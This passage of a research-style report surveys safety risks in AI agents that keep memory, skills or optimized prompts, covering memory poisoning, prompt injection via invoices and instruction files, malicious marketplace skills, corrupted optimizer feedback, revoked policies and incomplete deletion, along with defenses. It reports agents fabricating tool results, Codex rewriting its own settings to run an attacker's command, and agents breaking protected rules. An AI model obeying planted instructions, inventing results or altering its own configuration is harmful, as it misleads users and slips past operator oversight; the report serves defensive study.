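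Memory doesn't account for all of these unsafe rates. In the question test, removing it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round rate from 67.0% to 27.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 85.2% to 50.5%. In the tool-use test, removing it made little difference for the two Qwen models the researchers tried this with. Qwen3-32B was unsafe in 89.2% of final-round cases with or without memory. Its rate also rose from round to round without memory, probably because the later tasks were harder, so a rising rate in that test doesn't show that the memory was getting worse.

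The correction tool could also make results worse. When the same two models used A-MEM, a system that organizes an agent's notes, Qwen3-32B's final-round rate in the tool-use test rose from 72.3% with no defense to 84.3% with the correction tool. The paper's conclusion that the tool still helped with A-MEM holds for the questions but not for this test.

### Does this predict behavior in ordinary use?

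Most of these results measure what an agent does when someone asks for something harmful. The number of extra harmful actions in practice depends on how often that happens:

extra harmful actions = tasks × share of tasks that are harmful requests × rise in the unsafe rate

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks, one in a thousand is a harmful request, and memory raises the share of harmful requests it carries out by 12 percentage points. The agent would then carry out 12 more of those 100 requests. An internal expense agent might rarely receive a harmful request, but a public agent could receive many more, because an attacker who finds a weakness can keep using it.

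The results provide less evidence about harm that nobody asks for. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this harm by giving agents ordinary tasks. They tested 21 combinations of four agents and several methods for writing skills, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent learned from 18 tasks, half of them malicious, then started a new session with three harmless tasks, keeping only its skill library. For example, an agent might follow a request to send a project's private settings to an outside address and save this as a standard procedure. Later, when someone asked for the standard setup, it could send the settings again.

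The agents caused harm in an average of 13.1% of the new tasks, but in only 1.5% when harmless learning tasks replaced the malicious ones. This suggests that harmless experience makes agents much more likely to obey a bad request than to cause harm unprompted. However, in a follow-up with two of the combinations, agents that had seen no malicious tasks caused harm in an average of 16.0% of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5%. The results also come from only one model.

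Memory might also make agents less honest in ordinary work. Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool, then disabled the tool. GPT-4.1 made up a result in 60.0% of cases without memory and in 70.0% with about 1,300 stored plans from earlier research tasks. Qwen3-Coder-480B's rate rose from 63.3% to 73.3%. Each increase is only three tasks, so both could be chance. But an agent that invents a result when its tool fails could do harm without any malicious request.

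### What do the fixes cost?

The easiest fix is to tell the agent that its memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself. In Shao and colleagues' tests, this raised SE-Agent's refusals of malicious requests from 54.4% to 66.9% and lowered successful attacks from 20.6% to 13.1%. The agent still solved 60% of the 50 bug-fixing tasks. In the 40 cases with biased records, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The instruction is worth adding because it caused no measured drop in performance, but it restored less than half of the lost safety.

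Storing refusals works better but makes agents too cautious. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, agents with refusals in memory also completed fewer harmless tasks. On the household test, storing a mixture of refusals and completed harmful tasks gave results in between. Those agents did more useful work than agents with refusals alone, but were less safe. Xie and colleagues score only whether a response is unsafe, so their results don't show whether the correction tool also made agents too cautious.

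An operator can also screen what goes into memory. Mao and colleagues propose SafeEvolve, in which one model looks for unsafe steps in each new skill and another deletes or narrows them. The system then favors useful, low-risk skills and retires those that keep appearing in harmful tasks. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a set of harmless tasks. The researchers compared both with other defenses on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, after it had learned from malicious and harmless tasks.

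| Defense | New tasks with harm | New tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging skills only by usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper: safety skills and a separate monitor | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw: rule-based security checks | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest harm rate but completed far fewer tasks. Mao and colleagues present SafeEvolve-UP as the better compromise, but SecureClaw had a lower harm rate than SafeEvolve-UP and completed more tasks. The harm rates of these three differ very little, and each is based on 150 tasks, so a single task changes a rate by 0.7 points. Discarding skills that weren't useful also removed much of the harm and raised the completion rate by almost 19 points, so an operator might start there.

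These defenses were tested on skills learned partly from malicious tasks. They might work less well when every lesson in memory is harmless, because a screener would have no reason to delete a lesson like "break the task into smaller steps." An operator can catch a resulting decline in safety by giving the agent the same set of harmful and harmless requests before and after each memory update. The results would show whether the agent has become too compliant with harmful requests, or whether a fix has made it refuse too many harmless ones.

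## Who can alter stored text, and how can operators check it?

Harmless lessons can accidentally weaken an agent's refusals, but someone may also plant text for the agent to read. At least five parties can change what the expense agent reads later.

| Who | How they change the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Edits the prompt, installs skills and sets up the memory | The company rewrites its rule on tips |
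| Users | Give instructions or feedback that the agent remembers | An employee says that her manager has approved all her taxi claims |
| The agent itself | Writes and revises its own lessons | It notes that the finance form accepts any recent date |
| Other agents | Send it messages or write to a memory that it shares | A travel agent records the wrong spending limit |
| Strangers | Write the web pages, files, emails and skills that it reads | A hotel's invoice contains a sentence addressed to AI agents |

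The agent reads the hotel's invoice as part of its work and may copy the sentence into its notes, so the hotel can get text into those notes without an account on the company's system.

### Why does a stored instruction last?

Security researchers call it prompt injection when an agent finds instructions in a document and obeys them as if they came from its user. Without memory, the instructions leave the context when the session ends. If the agent saves them, the harness can retrieve them in later sessions, possibly without the document they came from, and a sentence written by a hotel may then look like company policy. An attacker who poisons the agent's memory this way can influence later sessions after reaching the agent only once.

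Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how long such an instruction keeps working. Their agents carried out sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with a new session for each task. In the first session, the researchers added a malicious instruction to something the agent read, then did nothing further. They counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's aim in later tasks, which depends on two things:

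share of later tasks affected = share in which the harness retrieves the planted text × share of those in which the agent acts on it

Researchers tested five memory systems on 93 sequences with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. They also tried planted text that a second model had revised to suit each system.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which it retrieved the original text | Later tasks affected by the original text | Later tasks affected by the revised text |
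|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM: linked notes | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora: facts linked to fuller records | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta: a core memory and other layers | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0: extracted facts | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti: a network of facts | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Four of the systems stored some version of the original text in nearly every run, so most of the differences arose after storage. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti kept the text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that did not include it.

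On all five systems, agents followed the revised text more often in later tasks than in the session where they first read it. With A-MEM, the rate was 44.0% in later tasks and 19.4% in the first session. A security test that ends with the first session could therefore underestimate the risk.

The planted text also spread. An agent that acts on an instruction may store a record of doing so, which can look like a precedent. In 37% to 63% of the cases where a system retrieved the revised text, the results included an entry that the system had written or rewritten after the first session. Deleting the original entry wouldn't remove these later ones.

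A long conversation history weakened the attacks. When agents started with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation in memory and then worked on mixed tasks, the planted text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks on any system, and none with Letta. But each run contained many tasks, and one success may be enough if the attacker wants a bank transfer. With Memora, the attack succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs.

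Yang and colleagues report that agents in these longer runs still completed most of their tasks, so an operator who watched only the completion rate might notice nothing. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attacks on memory succeeded 50.46% of the time on average across two agents. The attacks worked better on agents that read and wrote memory more aggressively, so the same memory use that helps an agent learn also exposes it to attack.

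### What has happened in real products?

Microsoft (2026) found businesses trying to plant advertising in the memories of AI assistants. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened a visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance.

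These figures count attempts and don't show how many assistants stored the request or gave biased advice because of it. Microsoft says the effects varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported problems in its own product, Copilot.

Shared skills have brought more serious attacks. In February 2026, Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and found 341 malicious ones (12%), according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. Koi Security linked 335 of them to a single campaign.

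OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, examine every skill. A language model reads each skill's instructions and scripts. ClawHub blocks skills that the scan identifies as malicious and leaves suspicious ones available with a warning. VirusTotal rescans every active skill daily in case a safe one has become malicious. OpenClaw warns that the scan can still miss a skill that tells an agent in ordinary language to do something harmful.

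Attackers can also plant instructions in the files that coding agents read when they start work. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes one such file that Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but told the agent to install malicious software. Forever's program blocked the installation. In the company's own tests, which mostly used a harmless substitute, OpenAI's Codex followed the instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Codex also changed its own settings so that every later session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

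Even models that resist most attacks can store false information. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes how a security researcher got Claude Opus 4.7 to save false memories for future chats. The researcher notes that recent Claude models are much harder to attack than earlier ones. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, a security specialist said in November 2026 that attackers don't yet use memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations come from researchers.

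### Can someone corrupt a prompt optimizer?

A prompt optimizer learns from queries and from scores or comments on the answers, and an attacker might tamper with either. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of tampering in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*. They ran TextGrad for 50 steps on harmful requests, starting from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and using GPT-4.1 both to answer and to rewrite the prompt. They measured how many of 300 other harmful requests the model fulfilled with each version of the prompt.

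| What the optimizer received | Score it was meant to raise | Harmful requests fulfilled at the start | Highest rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful queries | Correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Harmful queries, with a score for harmfulness in place of the real one | Helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Harmful queries containing fake scores | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% |
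| Harmful queries containing fake scores | Correctness | 8% | 56% |
| Harmful queries containing fake scores, with clear markers around each query | Helpfulness | 7% | 15% |

The researchers conclude that corrupted feedback is much more dangerous than corrupted queries. This holds for the helpfulness score, probably because that score also penalized harmful answers, which led the optimizer to write a more cautious prompt. But with the correctness score, harmful queries alone raised the rate to 27%, about as high as fake scores raised it with the helpfulness score.

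The two routes can overlap. The attacker put the fake scores inside the queries, and the optimizer treated them as real feedback, so someone who can only send queries to a system may be able to influence its feedback too. When 90% of the queries came from a mostly harmless collection, the rate rose from 8% to 18%. The study reports no run with the same mixture but without fake scores, so something else may have caused some of that rise.

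During the attack with fake scores, the average helpfulness score was 0.57, slightly above its starting value of 0.55. A developer who looked only at this number would have thought the optimizer was working. Reading the prompts would have helped, because the worst one included an explicit instruction to minimize refusals. Many of GEPA's prompts likewise described their exploits.

The defense in the last row marks where each query begins and ends, so that the optimizer can distinguish a fake score from a real one. It adds only a few tokens and didn't lower the helpfulness score, but the highest rate with it was still twice the starting rate. It also can't help if an attacker controls the real grader. For that case, Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent scores, but they didn't test this.

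### Why does a safety evaluation go out of date?

Suppose a developer evaluates an agent with weights θ and stored text s₀. After t tasks, the weights are the same but the text has changed:

evaluated agent: (θ, s₀)

working agent: (θ, sₜ)

The evaluation describes the working agent only if the new text doesn't change its behavior in important ways. Such text can change behavior a lot. The coding agent, for example, refused far fewer malicious requests after learning from ordinary bug fixes.

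*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-improving agents have no fixed part on which to base a security check, since even the checking code can change. This claim is too strong for agents with frozen weights, because an operator can also keep the harness fixed.

Lin and colleagues also tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent designed to improve itself. They report that all 40 persisted and that Hermes's security scanner blocked only one. The two figures may come from separate tests, since a blocked attack shouldn't persist, but the scanner evidently gave little protection.

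Developers' documents mostly describe a model's behavior at release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 covers malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, automated influence operations and resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

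Such resistance should make poisoned notes less dangerous, but it doesn't necessarily keep them out of memory. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents immediately followed the original planted text in 21% to 25% of runs, but four of the five memory systems stored it in about 98% or more. A system card can't cover the notes a customer's agent writes after the model's release.

Product documents describe controls but do not report test results. Microsoft says it filters known attacks, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets Copilot users view and delete saved memories.

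Some public tests include memory. Inspect Evals' *PersistBench* places stored memories in a model's prompt, with 200 cross-domain cases, 200 on sycophancy and 100 in which the memories should help. It tests a fixed set of memories, so it doesn't show what happens as an agent adds more. But it accepts other datasets, so an operator could build cases from an agent's current notes and rerun them as the notes change.

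### Recording where each note came from

A memory system can record where each note came from, such as the operator, a user or a web page. This record, called provenance, could stop the hotel's sentence from passing as company policy.

The system in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) limits what a note can authorize based on the note's origin, and it sets that limit when the note is first written. A note from a web page therefore can't authorize a payment, even if the agent reads it many sessions later. In tests of four published attacks, none of 1,152 attempts succeeded against an agent with this defense, compared with 38.2% against an agent without it. Both agents completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks. By design, the system doesn't stop notes from biasing an agent's answers, so it might not prevent the kind of advertising that Microsoft found.

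Checking each note's contents can also miss harm that depends on other notes. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that filters catch many openly harmful notes but miss some that do damage only in combination or under a particular condition. For example, one note might say that claims under $50 need no receipt, and another that employees can split a large bill into several claims. Either rule could be sensible alone, but together they would let someone claim any amount without a receipt.

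After a failure, the record of where stored text came from can help an investigator, but it may be huge. The logs that Deng and colleagues collected could reach tens of megabytes. Their best method found the faulty operation in 87.5% of failures with a simple searchable store, but in only 35% with EverMemOS, a more complex system. The method used about 300,000 tokens per failure.

### Comparing versions and asking a person

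Operators can use file-comparison software to see exactly which words changed between two versions of a text file. This works well for a single prompt or a list that the agent edits one item at a time. It helps much less if a model rewrites the whole memory after each task, because almost every line may be different.

The amount of text also makes checking difficult. If an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and writes one note per task, a person who spends 20 seconds on each note will need more than five and a half hours to read a day's notes. An operator could instead require approval only for notes that grant permission, change where money or data goes, or name a source to trust. The harness would have to recognize those notes reliably, and attackers would try to make their malicious notes look ordinary.

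People can also approve something harmful. Forever tested Claude Code with a custom instruction file that presented a dangerous settings change as part of a company's internal network. Claude Code normally asks a person before making such a change and often refuses suspicious ones, but it complied with this one in about half of the tests. Help Net Security points out that operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a downloaded text file.

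Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's memories and delete any they don't remember creating. This could expose a planted advertisement, but it relies on people remembering what they told an assistant weeks earlier.

### Testing a change before keeping it

The before-and-after tests that reveal weakened refusals can also help an operator reject an update that contains planted text. But they can easily miss an instruction that rarely takes effect. If a planted note affects 2% of tasks, the chance that 50 random test tasks will all look normal is:

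0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

The operator can make the new note's effect easier to detect by putting the note directly in the context for every test. Suppose the harness normally retrieves the note in 10% of tasks, and the agent acts on it in 20% of those. Including the note every time raises the share of tests affected from 2% to 20%, so at least one of 50 tests would almost certainly show the effect. But if the note applies only to an unusual situation, such as a claim above $10,000, the tests must include that situation.

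### Old rules and protected instructions

A company's own notes can also cause harm if they go out of date. Many memory systems mark an old rule as invalid but keep it on record. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether agents still act on such rules. It gave five memory systems a withdrawn policy that allowed a harmful action and a newer one that prohibited it. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release.

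Graphiti returned the withdrawn policy and ranked it above its replacement. Mem0 did the same, but only after the researchers changed a default setting. The models received both policies without the mark showing which was invalid, and chose the harmful action in 43.1% of trials.

| Defense | Harmful action chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Tell the model to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Check the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
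| Remove invalid records before the model reads anything | 0% |

Removing invalid records works only if the system has marked them. When the researchers instead supplied ordinary text saying that a policy had changed, Mem0 and two other systems marked none of the nine old policies as invalid. Graphiti marked four, and Zep marked six but didn't pass the marks on to the application using it. An operator who tells an agent about a new rule should therefore check that the old one is gone. Recording where each rule came from wouldn't help, because both came from the company.

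An expiry date can remove a note without anyone having to notice it is out of date. This suits exchange rates and temporary permissions, but it also discards lessons that are still correct, and a planted instruction can cause harm before it expires. Some systems only make old notes less likely to appear in searches. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a suitable query can still retrieve them.

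Operators can also put important rules in a part of the prompt that the agent can't edit. In five of Shen and colleagues' scenarios, the prompt explicitly prohibited the harmful action, and agents still chose it in 12.9% of trials. In the four scenarios without such a rule, they chose it in 81.0%. The scenarios differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the rule's effect. One protected rule allowed backups to be deleted only with written approval from the head of security, and agents broke it in 46.1% of trials.

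A limit in the harness's code is safer than a written instruction that the model might ignore. For example, the expense agent's payment tool could accept only bank accounts listed in the company's staff records. The operator would also have to prevent the agent from changing that code, since some of the systems described earlier can edit their own harness.

### Is stored text really easier to remove than weights?

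Letta, the company that makes one of the memory systems Yang and colleagues tested, argues that text has a clear advantage over weights because people can read it, compare versions and restore an earlier one. To make an agent forget something, Letta says, they can "just delete the tokens." These claims are largely true of a single prompt.

Restoring an old version is simple, but the operator has to know which version to restore. A planted instruction can stay inactive for weeks, so the latest copy that seemed to work may already contain it. Restoring the memory also won't recall a sent email, remove a note from another agent's memory or reverse a change to settings stored elsewhere, like the one Codex made.

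Deleting a single item is harder than Letta suggests. *MemCut* (2026) tested assistants after deleting the message in which a user had revealed a fact, along with some text derived from it. The assistants then answered fewer questions about the fact, but it could still be recovered from the remaining text in 85–99% of cases. Searching for related entries and deleting up to ten of them lowered this to 48–86%. Having a language model choose what to delete lowered it to 39–76%.

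Summaries are only part of the reason facts remain recoverable after deletion. One of the systems stored only the original messages, yet 59% to 62% of the facts were still recoverable after the search and deletions. Other messages can reveal the same fact, as when someone deletes their employer's name but leaves a message that mentions its address.

Agents that write their own memories create more copies of stored text. In one *Forget the Lineage* (2026) run, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Later memories can draw on earlier ones, so a detail may pass through several rewrites. Deleted text can also survive in backups and database files. The researchers found that one version of Mem0 copied the text of deleted memories into a history table. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes recording which messages came from which, so that a system can delete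 everything derived from the original.

Operators who want to investigate past errors have a reason to keep old copies that a complete deletion would remove. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps every revision for auditing but leaves outdated ones out of ordinary searches. This protects the agent from a bad note as long as the searches work as intended, but it doesn't satisfy a user who wants the information deleted.

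Text is much easier to inspect and correct than weights when an agent has one prompt and a few dozen separate notes. The advantage shrinks when a model has written thousands of notes that draw on one another. If an operator can't find every copy of a planted instruction, the safest remedy may be to erase the memory and rebuild it from trusted records. A developer who trained the weights could similarly restore a saved copy or remove any weights added with LoRA, but an operator with stored text can read the trusted records before reusing them and leave out the one that caused the problem.
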